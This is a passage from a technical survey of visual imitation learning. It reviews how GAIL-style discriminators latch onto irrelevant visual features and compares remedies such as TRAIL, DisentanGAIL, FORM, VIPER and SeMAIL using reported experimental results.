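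*TERRA* (2026) also uses the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, to bound how well any alignment can do. Within each domain, it measures the distance between two state-action pairs by comparing where they lead and what reward they earn. Under a normalisation condition, every mapping from one domain to the other has an error of at least half the discrepancy between them. In pure visual mismatch, the two environments have the same states, dynamics and rewards. If the occupancies of the underlying states are also equal, the discrepancy is zero, so the bound allows a perfect alignment but doesn't show how to find one from images.

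## Irrelevant blocks on the table: the TRAIL experiments

One way to look for such an alignment is through the discriminator's features. If a clean image and a noisy image of the same pose have identical features, a discriminator that receives only those features can't give the two images different rewards. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) trained features of this kind in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, for agents whose view differs from the demonstration in camera angle or object colour.

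### Hiding the environment from the discriminator

Their network has three parts. A feature extractor $F$ turns each image into a vector. A behaviour classifier takes the vectors of two images four steps apart and predicts whether an expert was acting, and this prediction becomes the agent's reward. A domain classifier takes a single vector and predicts which environment the image came from. Both classifiers learn to be as accurate as possible, while the extractor has to help the first and hinder the second:

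$$\min_{F}\;L_{\text{behaviour}}-\kappa\,L_{\text{domain}}.$$

The two terms are the classifiers' losses, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight goes to hiding the environment. A gradient reversal layer sits between the extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient that goes back to the extractor. If a stronger response to dark backgrounds would help the domain classifier, training weakens the extractor's response to them.

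This would not work in ordinary GAIL, because every expert image comes from the expert environment and every agent image from the learning environment. Features that removed information about the environment would also remove information about who was acting. Stadie and colleagues therefore record failures as well as successes in the expert environment. For the walker, this would mean filming it falling over in front of the plain background, which is easy in a simulator but impossible if only a fixed set of good demonstrations is available.

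The method learned reasonable policies in three small simulated tasks. In two of them, moving a point to a target and reaching with a two-jointed arm, the camera angles differed by about 40 degrees. In the third, balancing a pendulum, only the colour of the pole changed. Good performance depended on the domain classifier in all three, but a large $\kappa$ destroyed information that the reward needed. The method failed when Stadie and colleagues changed the pendulum's camera angle as well as the pole's colour. They attributed this to the scene having no target point, which left too little information in the invariant features.

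### Limiting the information instead of removing it

The stated aim of third-person imitation is to reduce the mutual information between features and environment to zero. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) argue that this aim is wrong and that third-person imitation works only because it penalises the information loosely.

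In their toy example, an observation consists of two binary digits, one giving the environment and the other showing whether the agent is at its target. The expert is at the target in four of its six frames, and the agent in one of six. A frame that shows the target therefore has a 4/5 probability of coming from the expert environment, compared with 1/2 for a frame picked at random. The useful digit carries about 0.20 bits of information about the environment, so a limit of zero on such information would force the features to drop that digit. The conflict disappears only when the agent reaches the target as often as the expert does, and by then it hardly needs the reward.

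DisentanGAIL limits how much information its features may carry about the environment. The limit is 0.99 bits on the demonstrations and the agent's practice data, just below the one bit that would identify the environment with certainty. On recordings of random behaviour from both environments, the limit is 0.001 bits. A separate network estimates the information, and the penalty grows when the estimate exceeds the limit. Because an extractor can learn an encoding that the estimator misses, DisentanGAIL runs two estimators and uses the higher figure.

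The first limit is very loose. A feature that names the wrong environment once in about 1,150 frames still carries only 0.99 bits. Even so, it helped in the experiments, as these scores for changes in appearance show (0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert):

| Method | Reaching, camera tilted | Pendulum, recoloured |
|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Without the random-behaviour data | 0.586 | 0.794 |
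| Gradient reversal in the same network | 0.550 | 0.826 |
| No restriction on the features | 0.200 | 0.677 |

The pendulum scores vary too much between runs to distinguish the methods, but the differences on the reaching task are large. Some of the benefit of the random-behaviour data may arise because Cetin and Celiktutan also give it to the discriminator as extra examples of failure. On four harder tasks that changed the robot's body as well as its appearance, DisentanGAIL scored between 0.71 and 0.92, compared with 0.25 to 0.66 without restrictions.

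Tightening the first limit to 0.25 bits made little difference on the reaching task but lowered the pendulum score from 0.918 to 0.720 when both body and appearance differed. The features also carried less information about the true reward under tighter limits, as the toy example predicts.

### Why a better agent can get a worse reward

Both methods assume that the expert and the agent work in recognisably different environments. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) showed that a discriminator can rely on irrelevant features even when the expert and the agent share the same environment. They call this problem spurious association and their remedy TRAIL.

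Early in training, a robot arm that has not learned to lift a block moves very differently from the expert's, so the discriminator can tell them apart by their behavior. As the agent improves, this difference shrinks. In terms of the odds $r\lambda$ from the earlier calculation, the pose evidence $r$ approaches 1, and only the distractor evidence $\lambda$ still separates the two sources. The discriminator can still lower its training loss by using any difference it finds, so it comes to depend on brightness or the position of an unused block. A successful lift then earns little more reward than a failed one, and the agent's performance gets worse.

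Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this effect in BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent follows written instructions. They used the true reward to remove the agent's successful episodes from the discriminator's training data, without showing that reward to the agent. This cut the practice needed at least tenfold. Plain GAIL solved none of the four levels they tried. The test is a useful diagnosis because the filter changes only which examples the discriminator is trained to label as failures.

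With clean demonstrations and a noisy agent, the discriminator can rely on the background from the start, before the agent has improved at all.

### Constraining sets and early stopping

TRAIL gives the discriminator examples that it should be unable to classify. The designer chooses two constraining sets, $\mathcal I_E$ from the expert's data and $\mathcal I_A$ from the agent's, whose images differ only in irrelevant ways. These images can come from running a random policy in both settings, or from the first few frames of every episode, before the expert or the agent has done anything useful. If the discriminator can tell the two sets apart, it must be using spurious features.

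At each training step, TRAIL measures the discriminator's accuracy on equal numbers of images from the two sets:

$$\text{acc}=\tfrac12\Pr_{s\in\mathcal I_E}\!\left[D(s)\ge\tfrac12\right]+\tfrac12\Pr_{s\in\mathcal I_A}\!\left[D(s)<\tfrac12\right].$$

It then maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf 1[\text{acc}\ge\tfrac12]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A),$$

Here $G$ is the discriminator's objective in GAIL, summed over a batch of images. The first term applies $G$ to expert images $s_E$ and agent images $s_A$. The second applies $G$ in reverse to the constraining images $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ includes this term only when the accuracy is at least one half.

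Suppose a batch has ten constraining images from each side, and the discriminator classifies nine of the expert's and seven of the agent's correctly. Its accuracy is 0.8, so the reversed term pushes it towards the wrong answers. Once it gets only nine of the twenty right, the term disappears. Without this switch, training could continue until the discriminator was confidently wrong about all the constraining images. It would then still be using the spurious features, but with the labels swapped.

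When the chosen images come from a random policy, TRAIL's constraint is close to DisentanGAIL's second limit, since both require data without purposeful behaviour to be indistinguishable. But DisentanGAIL restricts what the features contain, while TRAIL restricts only the discriminator's outputs on the chosen images, so TRAIL's features may still contain the distractor and affect the reward elsewhere in an episode.

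The second component, actor early stopping, keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data. TRAIL restarts an episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row. The goal then appears mainly in expert images, so the discriminator can still use it to identify expert behaviour. A fixed stopping time can also work well, but the best one differs between tasks. Early stopping preserves the pose evidence $r$ but does not address $\lambda$.

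*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) handles successful agent episodes without cutting them short. It treats the agent's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and uses the demonstrations to estimate how the successes contribute to the loss. This assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's. They don't under visual mismatch, so the background can still distinguish the agent's episodes from the demonstrations.

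### Lifting a red block among other blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL with two simulated robot arms, a Jaco with a 20 × 20 cm work area and a Sawyer with a 35 × 35 cm one. For each task, a person recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a hand controller. Evaluation episodes lasted 200 steps, and the agent earned one point for each step on which the task was solved. The imitating agents did not receive this reward in training and did not need the expert's actions.

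All the discriminators trained on images augmented with noise and random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation, cropping and rotation. Unless stated otherwise, the constraining sets consisted of the first ten frames of each episode.

The first four tasks were lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block, all without deliberately added distractors. TRAIL matched the human expert on all four. Plain GAIL failed, and GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on every task and failed completely at insertion. An agent that received the true reward and had the demonstrations in its memory solved only lifting. The true reward comes only on success, whereas a learned reward can guide an agent before its first success.

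Żołna and colleagues then made the gripper a different colour in the agent's practice than in the demonstrations. This test is the closest to visual mismatch, because every expert image differs from every agent image in the same irrelevant way. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, even though its augmentation already varied brightness and saturation. TRAIL did better than the human demonstrator.

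The next test restored the gripper and added two blocks, one blue and one green, that were irrelevant to lifting the red one. The baseline discriminators memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. An agent's episode almost never starts with exactly one of those layouts, so a discriminator can identify the expert from the layout alone.

A variant of the task confirms this explanation. In it, the agent's practice starts from positions taken from the demonstrations, so the layout cannot be used to tell the agent's attempts from the demonstrations. GAIL with early stopping performed much better in this variant, even though its evaluation still used ordinary random layouts, which shows that the extra blocks had not made lifting too hard.

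The following scores are approximate averages of the best reward in the first 12 hours of training:

| Method | Lift, augmented | Lift, not augmented | Lift with extra blocks, augmented | Lift with extra blocks, not augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 | 30 | 5 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 165 | 180 | 10 |

Extra blocks can't make lifting easier, so TRAIL's rise from 155 to 180 suggests that differences of this size mean little. The fall from 180 to 10 without augmentation is much larger, so the constraining sets needed augmentation to work on this task. This is probably because they cover only the early frames. A discriminator trained repeatedly on the same later images can memorise the individual images and still perform at chance on the opening frames.

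To check for memorisation more directly, Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. TRAIL's discriminator scored them about the same as the training demonstrations. The discriminator of GAIL with early stopping scored the training demonstrations near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, which means it misclassified competent human lifts as the agent's.

They also replaced the discriminator with an oracle that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame 0, as a perfect detector of spurious features would. On plain lifting, agents still earned roughly half of TRAIL's reward. They could do this because they train on a memory that includes the demonstrations, so actions that lead towards demonstrated states can gain value even if the agent's own frames get no reward. With the extra blocks, the oracle agents averaged less than 5. A moderate score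 on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything about the task.

### How far generic regularisation goes

Żołna and colleagues claim that augmentation and general limits on the discriminator can't always solve the problem. Part of their argument is about causal identification. When two features both predict the label in the training data, it is impossible to tell from the data alone which one matters. *CIVIL* (2025) gives an example from cloned policies. A person knows that a robot should attend to a cup, but if a bowl's position predicts the cup's position in the demonstrations, the robot may learn to follow the bowl, which does no harm until someone moves the bowl independently of the cup.

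The other part is specific to the blocks. To reward lifting, a discriminator must find the red block in an image, and a network that can do this can usually find the blue one too. A restriction that made all block positions hard to detect would also remove the useful signal. When the spurious feature is simpler than the useful one, a strong restriction may even make the discriminator rely on it more.

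The experiments mostly support the claim. GAIL with augmentation and early stopping reached only about 30 with the extra blocks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, helped plain GAIL slightly but didn't stop it from failing when distractors were present.

Random features are a partial exception. In this baseline, a convolutional network with random weights processes the image, and only a tiny discriminator on top of it learns. It did reasonably well with the extra blocks, and with early stopping it was the only method besides TRAIL to beat behavioural cloning there. It still earned less reward than TRAIL and remained prone to overfitting.

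A tiny network has difficulty memorising a hundred exact block layouts but may detect a raised block fairly easily, so limiting capacity can favour the right feature in this task. When the gripper is always a different colour, or the background is always noisy, the irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the relevant one, and even a tiny discriminator could probably pick it up from random features. The partial success therefore shows that generic limits can help, but not that they are reliable.

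The constraints don't always beat generic regularisation either. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, learned rewards from stored robot data without new practice. Compared with generic regularisation alone, constraining sets from early frames raised the score from 173 to 224 on a sliding task but lowered it from 232 to 178 on stacking a banana. Positive-unlabelled learning beat generic regularisation alone on both tasks, scoring 214 and 257. An agent trained on the true reward scored 312 and 300. The demonstrations came from the same pool of recordings as the other data, so there was no consistent difference in appearance for the constraints to remove.

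### What the designer has to know, and distractors that change

TRAIL requires the designer to know which parts of the data contain no task behavior, but not to list the possible distractors. Early frames qualify if the expert and agent start from the same distribution of states. If the demonstrations begin with the gripper already above the block and the agent's episodes don't, TRAIL will train the discriminator to ignore the gripper's position, which the reward depends on.

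A random policy avoids this dependence on the opening frames, but running one requires access to the expert's setting. In a test that combined the changed gripper with the extra blocks, the two ways of building the sets worked about equally well, and both clearly beat GAIL. Żołna and colleagues preferred early frames because they need no new data and can still be used when the expert's equipment is no longer available.

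We can infer little from this result about distractors that change during an episode, because the gripper's colour is constant and the blocks' starting layout is visible from the first frame. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable constraining sets could be difficult or impossible to build if distributions shift over time.

If white noise or a black mask has the same statistics throughout the episode, the first ten frames represent it well. With a background video, those frames still show the contrast between a plain wall and a moving picture, so TRAIL may train the discriminator to ignore that contrast in general. But if each episode lasts 1,000 steps and the video advances one frame per step, the constraining sets include only the first 1 per cent of what appears behind the walker. The discriminator can still use anything that appears only later, such as a lamp that comes on at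 step 300.

In an ablation on two tasks, using 1 to 20 early frames worked well, but performance gradually declined beyond that, presumably because later frames begin to show the task. Full-length episodes of random behaviour cover changes that depend only on time, but they would still miss a distractor that depends on skill, such as the part of a room that comes into view only when the walker stands up.

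### Using several settings to find the irrelevant features

Methods based on causal invariance use variation between settings, such as different experts or starting conditions, instead of uninformative images chosen by the designer. A relevant feature should predict expertise equally well in every setting, while a spurious one may predict it well in one and poorly in another. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) added a penalty based on this idea to the discriminator.

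If $f$ is the discriminator's log-odds and $L_e$ its classification loss in setting $e$, the regularised loss is

$$L_e(f)+\eta\left(\left.\frac{\partial L_e(wf)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. The factor $w$ always equals 1. Its derivative indicates whether the discriminator would do better in this setting by being more or less confident.

Suppose a feature moves the log-odds up or down by 2, giving 88 per cent confidence. If the feature is right 88 per cent of the time in the first setting, the derivative there is zero. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time in the second, the derivative there is 0.56 and its square is 0.32. No single level of confidence suits both settings, so the discriminator can lower the penalty by relying less on the feature.

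By this calculation, the penalty is also weak under visual mismatch. If every demonstration is clean and every agent image is noisy, the background identifies the expert correctly 100 per cent of the time in every setting. As confidence grows, the derivative shrinks, to about 0.0005 in size at log-odds of 10, and the penalty almost vanishes. To show that the background is spurious, the data would need to include settings where its link to the expert changes, for example because some demonstrations contain noise.

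Ovinnikov and Buhmann worked with lists of physical quantities and left images to future work. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, the penalty raised GAIL's score on all four simulated bodies, for example from 2,163 to 4,291 on the four-legged ant. With another algorithm, a simpler gradient penalty scored higher than theirs on the half-cheetah (4,118 against 2,788). They report a consistent benefit in a two-dimensional navigation task, but in one of its four configurations, unregularised GAIL scored higher than GAIL with the penalty at every weight tested.

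In a follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) used the penalty to learn a reward, then trained a new policy from scratch on that reward in a simulator with altered physics. When they changed the body masses and took the reward from GAIL's discriminator, the walking robot scored 1,173 with the penalty, 328 without any penalty, and 553 with one that only keeps the reward smooth. During the original adversarial training, however, the causal penalty had no significant effect, and its best weight depended strongly on the data and task. The evidence that the penalty helps is therefore stronger for reusing a finished reward under new physics than for correcting a discriminator while the agent learns from it.

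*Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that produces the variation artificially. Its network splits each observation into a state code and a noise code, and a decoder rebuilds the observation from both. The method then searches for small changes to the noise code that alter the state code as much as possible after decoding and encoding again. Training penalises these changes to the state code, so it becomes less sensitive to the noise.

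The new method did better than gradient reversal in unseen environments, even though only gradient reversal had the environment labels. The tests used three simulated control tasks with added spurious inputs and an Atari game with rotated frames. However, the demonstrations came from five different environments, so they had more visual variety than a single clean set.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) applies the same principle directly to training robot policies that take images and language instructions. It uses predicted features of future observations as supervision and suppresses the parts that reflect only appearance. Under changes in camera, lighting, background and sensor noise, its policies had the highest average success rate among comparable methods and lost less performance. Training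 doesn't use a discriminator's reward, so the result doesn't show whether the same features would stop a discriminator from exploiting the background.

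## Judging transitions instead of appearances: the FORM experiments

A more radical remedy is to stop using a classifier. In *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021) train one network to predict the expert's next observation and another to predict the agent's. Their method, the Future Observation Reward Model (FORM), rewards a step according to how much more likely it is under the expert's network than under the agent's. If both networks predict an irrelevant feature equally well, it has no effect on the reward, even if it never appeared in the demonstrations.

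### From whole sequences to a reward for each step

Let $X=(x_0,x_1,\dots)$ be all the observations in an episode. The demonstrator produces this sequence with probability $p^D(X)$, and the imitating agent, whose policy has parameters $\theta$, produces it with probability $p^I_\theta(X)$. Neither includes actions, so the demonstrations need not record them. FORM minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

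$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p^I_\theta}\bigl[\log p^I_\theta(X)-\log p^D(X)\bigr].$$

The average is over the agent's own sequences, which it can collect by practising. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\log p(X)=\log p(x_0)+\sum_{t\ge1}\log p(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The policy has no influence on the first observation, so its term drops out. If each prediction uses only the previous observation, the reward for a step is

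$$r_t=\log p^D(x_t\mid x_{t-1})-\log p^I(x_t\mid x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the walker is upright and both models predict that its torso will stay at the same height. The standard deviation is 1 cm in the demonstrator's model and 2 cm in the agent's. The reward is 0.69 for a step with no change in height and −2.68 for a drop of 3 cm. Averaged over the agent's steps, the reward is −0.81. This average rises to zero, its maximum, when the agent moves as steadily as the demonstrator.

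Jaegle and colleagues call the two networks effect models because each predicts the combined effect of a policy and the physics. An ordinary dynamics model also takes the action as input.

Training has two stages. The first trains the demonstrator model to maximise the log-probability of each step in the recordings. After 2 million updates, this model stays fixed. In the second stage, the agent acts in its environment and stores its experience. Each update draws a batch of this experience, computes rewards with both models, improves the policy, and trains the agent model on the same batch so that it keeps up with the changing policy.

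The reward depends on $\theta$ through the agent model, but the policy update can treat it as a fixed number. The extra gradient term averages to zero over the agent's own data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^I_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p^I_\theta(X)\bigr]=\nabla_\theta\int p^I_\theta(X)\,dX=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

In practice the stored experience is slightly out of date, but training remained stable. The two log-probabilities have opposite signs, but the method is not adversarial, because each model is trained only to predict its own data.

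### The term that a discriminator adds

GAIL from Observation (GAIfO) is a version of GAIL whose discriminator receives observations without actions. If it sees two successive observations, the log-odds of the best possible discriminator are

$$\log\frac{p^D(x_{t-1},x_t)}{p^I(x_{t-1},x_t)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p^D(x_t\mid x_{t-1})}{p^I(x_t\mid x_{t-1})}}_{\text{FORM's reward}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p^D(x_{t-1})}{p^I(x_{t-1})}}_{\text{marginal term}}.$$

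FORM leaves out the marginal term, which compares how often the expert and the agent visit the earlier observation. If that observation contains a feature that never appears in the expert's demonstrations, $p^D(x_{t-1})$ is zero and the whole expression is minus infinity, no matter how well the agent then moves.

The marginal term also contains useful evidence, such as how rarely the expert lies on the floor. FORM has to get this evidence from transitions instead. Falling over is an unlikely transition for the expert, and so is staying down when the expert would get up.

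The argument also has a gap when the expert never visited $x_{t-1}$. Both $p^D(x_{t-1},x_t)$ and $p^D(x_{t-1})$ are then zero, so the demonstrations do not determine the conditional probability $p^D(x_t\mid x_{t-1})$. The demonstrator model still outputs a number, but only by extrapolating. FORM's robustness to unseen features therefore depends on how well the demonstrator model extrapolates, not on the formula alone.

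### Patterns from a limited pool

Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using lists of physical quantities instead of images. They appended $N$ binary digits ($N$ = 8 or 16) to each list and kept them fixed throughout an episode. The expert's patterns came from a pool of $M$, while the agent could receive any of the $2^N$ patterns. They compared this to recording demonstrations in a few rooms and then using the robot in others.

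The chance that the agent's pattern occurs anywhere in the demonstrations is $M/2^N$ if the patterns in the pool are all different:

| Pool size $M$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | nearly 100% (only 256 patterns exist) | 1.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 0.015% |
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.0015% |

Each task had 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, which was enough for mostly satisfactory imitation without distractors. Every result is an average over three training runs.

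The comparison included two ways of regularising GAIfO. A gradient penalty penalises sharp changes in the discriminator's output between expert and agent data. A variational bottleneck, used in the variant VAIfO, limits how much information the discriminator keeps about its input. The other baselines were behavioural cloning, which used the expert's actions, and behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which first infers the actions from successive observations.

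Without distractors, FORM has no overall advantage over well-regularised discriminators:

| Method | Average of 13 tasks | Walker, stand | Cheetah, run | Humanoid, stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 914 | 994 | 931 | 906 |
| FORM | 860 | 985 | 828 | 705 |
| GAIfO | 610 | 989 | 608 | 5 |
| GAIfO with gradient penalty | 864 | 985 | 921 | 856 |
| VAIfO | 776 | 989 | 820 | 258 |
| VAIfO with gradient penalty | 880 | 986 | 918 | 864 |
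| Behavioural cloning | 529 | 732 | 228 | 781 |
| BCO | 235 | 386 | 76 | 10 |

FORM tolerated the distractors better than GAIfO. With eight extra digits, FORM maintained its performance as the pool shrank to ten patterns, while GAIfO with the gradient penalty had dropped significantly by that point. With 16 digits, the penalised GAIfO deteriorated more severely, even with 100 patterns in the pool, while FORM still did well on most tasks. Adding a variational bottleneck did not remove GAIfO's sensitivity to the distractors, with or without the gradient penalty.

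The exception was Humanoid Stand, where behavioural cloning still performed well with distractors. But cloning also beat FORM on this task without distractors, 781 to 705, so the distractor digits explain only part of FORM's weakness there.

On Walker Run, with eight digits and a pool of ten, Jaegle and colleagues also compared a pattern from the demonstrations with a new one. FORM's predictions barely differed between the two, and its agent ran well with both. The penalised GAIfO agent's behaviour depended heavily on the pattern, and the agent largely failed at the task.

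### How much of the advantage comes from the formula

The test does not isolate the effect of removing the marginal term. The GAIfO discriminators in the main comparison received a single observation, so their log-odds were $\log p^D(x_t)-\log p^I(x_t)$, with no transition term. One observation still shows how the body is moving, because the physical quantities include velocities. Jaegle and colleagues chose this version because discriminators with two observations overfitted more easily. Without distractors or regularisation, adding a second observation lowered GAIfO's score on Cheetah Run from 608 to 6. With the gradient penalty, the two versions scored about the same on Cheetah Run (921 and 920), and the second observation raised the score on Hopper Stand from 749 to 948. A penalised discriminator with two observations would have been a closer comparison for the distractor test.

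The reward formula also matters. GAIfO applied a softplus to the discriminator's log-odds, which gives GAIL's usual reward $-\log(1-D)$. Unlike the plain log-odds, this reward flattens out on unfamiliar patterns even when the discriminator is ideal. The experiment doesn't show how much of FORM's lead would remain against a GAIfO agent rewarded with the log-odds.

FORM also needs regularisation. Its demonstrator model is trained partly on its own predictions, with limits on the size of its weights, and learns to predict up to five steps ahead, though the reward uses only the next step. In a separate test on Humanoid Run, predicting one step ahead gave a score of 266, compared with 616 for five. Jaegle and colleagues suspect that moderate regularisation keeps $\log p^D$ from falling towards minus infinity on transitions that are missing from the demonstrations. They also found that the demonstrator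 model's training likelihood is a poor guide to how well the agent will do, so they had to train the agent to find out whether the model was good enough.

The pool size affects what the demonstrator model can learn about a distractor. With ten randomly chosen patterns, there is about a 97 per cent chance that all 16 digits take both values somewhere in the demonstrations. The model can then learn to copy every digit from the previous step, a rule that also works for new patterns. With only one pattern, each digit always has the same value. Copying the digit and remembering its value then fit the data equally well, but only copying works when the pattern changes.

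If a FORM model memorizes its training data, prediction errors can be penalized very heavily. The predicted standard deviation can be as small as 0.0001, and at that value an error of 1 lowers the log-density by 50 million. This may be why Jaegle and colleagues report stability with as few as ten patterns but not with one. Clean demonstrations with a single plain background resemble the one-pattern case, so the favourable results at $M=10$ don't carry over directly to visual mismatch.

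### Noise and moving backgrounds

Suppose an observation consists of a relevant part $s$ and a distractor $c$ that changes independently of it. If both models represent this correctly, FORM's reward splits into two terms:

$$r_t=\log\frac{p^D(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{p^I(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}+\log\frac{p^D(c_t\mid c_{t-1})}{p^I(c_t\mid c_{t-1})}.$$

For a fixed pattern, the distractor term vanishes once both models have learned to copy the digits. White noise can't be predicted from one step to the next, but the term would still vanish if the demonstrations contained noise with the same statistics, because both models would learn the same spread of values. With clean demonstrations, only the agent model learns about the noise.

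Suppose the demonstrator model predicts a background pixel with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the agent's images contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The distractor term then averages about −47 for that pixel. This penalty would do little harm if it were the same for every pose.

But a demonstrator model's predictions can be more certain in some poses than in others. If the predicted standard deviation rises to 0.02 in a pose where the leg might move across the pixel, the average penalty shrinks from 47 to about 10. The agent gains about 37 per pixel by choosing poses with less certain predictions, whether or not the expert would choose them. More practice would not average this error out. The noise also enters the model through the previous observation, so it can distort the prediction itself.

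A background video is partly predictable because successive frames resemble each other. The agent model can learn this from practice, but a demonstrator model that has seen only a plain wall may not. *StarWM* includes a harder version that shows a random frame of the video at every step, so the previous frame no longer predicts the next one. Even a demonstrator model that had learned to copy the background would fail there.

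### Likelihood rewards on images

Later work has used likelihood rewards on images, but has not tested them with clean demonstrations and a noisy or moving background during the agent's practice. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced VIPER, which starts from the same divergence as FORM. A video model learns from expert recordings, and the agent's reward is the log-likelihood of each new frame given the preceding ones. VIPER uses an exploration bonus in place of FORM's agent model. To make prediction manageable, it compresses each 64 × 64 image into a small grid of codes and predicts the codes. On 15 Control Suite tasks in which the expert and the agent looked the same, VIPER came close to expert performance without the true reward.

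A feature that never varies in the demonstrations can become an accidental distractor when it changes, as the scoreboard did in the Atari game Pong. In the expert videos, the opponent's score is always zero. Once the opponent had scored against the learning agent, the display showed a score that wasn't in the video model's training videos, and the agent behaved more erratically. Hiding the scoreboard when training the video model made the learned policies more stable. The score reflects earlier mistakes, but it doesn't affect how the agent should play the next ball.

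VIPER can tolerate some constant changes in appearance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) trained grey agents with videos of orange experts on eight Control Suite tasks, and VIPER still performed reasonably well. It collapsed when the agent also had a thicker body, which changed the dynamics as well as the appearance. Their method, XIPER, translates the agent's frames into the expert's appearance before scoring them with the video model, and it did better than VIPER on most tasks. The translator learns from random behaviour in both the agent's and the expert's settings, so it needs more than a fixed set of expert demonstrations. On real-robot images, the translator removed cables and other hardware, and the resulting rewards followed the true ones, but they did not train a robot policy with these rewards.

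Likelihood can fall even when a video shows correct behaviour in an ordinary setting. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that VIPER's reward dropped clearly on expert videos it had not seen in training, across seven Meta-World tasks. Their alternative generates possible next frames from the recent history and gives a higher reward when these frames vary less. This reward does not score the actual next frame, but a distractor can still affect it through the history. Their agents also received the true reward for success and a bonus for exploration.

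Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who developed the DiTaR method, measured this visual sensitivity in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. They altered the camera or lighting in expert videos, kept the behaviour the same, and recorded how much each reward changed.

| Change to the video | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | DiTaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, heavy lighting change | 49.7% | 39.3% | 19.4% |
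| Meta-World, camera turned 8° | 40.9% | 44.7% | 28.3% |
| Real robot, heavy lighting change | 29.5% | 21.0% | 1.6% |
| Real robot, camera turned 8° | 16.1% | 34.7% | 4.3% |

DiTaR predicts a compressed representation of the task instead of the full image. It first trains a decoder to reconstruct video from a language instruction and a small code for everything else. It then freezes the decoder and replaces the instruction with a second code, which must capture the missing task information from the video. The reward is the recent change in how well this second code fits the model's predictions. DiTaR averaged 94.3 per cent success on 12 Meta-World tasks, compared with 67.2 per cent for a representation trained only to reconstruct the video.

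The representation clearly helped, but these agents also received the true reward for success, and the main tests didn't add distractors. The measured shifts are only indirect evidence about learning under visual mismatch, because the shifts may be the same for every behaviour.

*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) restores FORM's comparison between expert and agent. It trains a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, to predict the next observation under either an "expert" or an "agent" label. The difference between the model's errors under the two labels approximates FORM's log-ratio. A version trained only on expert data and then frozen did poorly on most of the eight tasks, which suggests that the agent can exploit an expert model that never learns from the agent's own behaviour.

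Their full method, DIFO, matched or beat the best baseline on all eight tasks, two of which used images. But it trains the log-ratio as a classifier, and the best classifier for pairs of observations includes the marginal term that FORM leaves out, so it could still identify the agent by an unfamiliar background.

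## Separating the controllable from the rest: the SeMAIL experiments

A discriminator can't exploit the background if the representation it receives leaves the background out. *SeMAIL* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the agent's actions to identify what to leave out. The walker's legs respond to its motor commands, while the traffic in a video behind it doesn't. SeMAIL learns a separate predictive model for each of these parts and gives the policy and the discriminator only the representation of the controllable part. It needs the expert's actions as well as the images, but no recordings of failure or random behaviour from the expert environment.

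### V-MAIL: practising inside a learned model

SeMAIL extends V-MAIL, which Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*. V-MAIL learns a world model, a set of networks that predict what the agent's actions will lead to. An encoder $q$ compresses each image $x_t$, together with what came before, into a short vector $z_t$, the latent state. A transition model $\hat T$ predicts that latent state before the image arrives, and a decoder $\hat U$ rebuilds the image from it. Training maximises

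$$\sum_t\Bigl[\log\hat U(x_t\mid z_t)-D_{KL}\bigl(q(z_t\mid x_t,z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\|\,\hat T(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second charges for anything in the latent state that the transition model could not have predicted.

After each real episode, V-MAIL updates the world model on recordings from the expert and the agent. It then runs the current policy inside the model to produce short imagined trajectories. The discriminator $D$ compares their latent states and actions with the expert's, and the policy maximises $\log D$. Because all the networks are differentiable, V-MAIL can calculate how changing an action would change later rewards.

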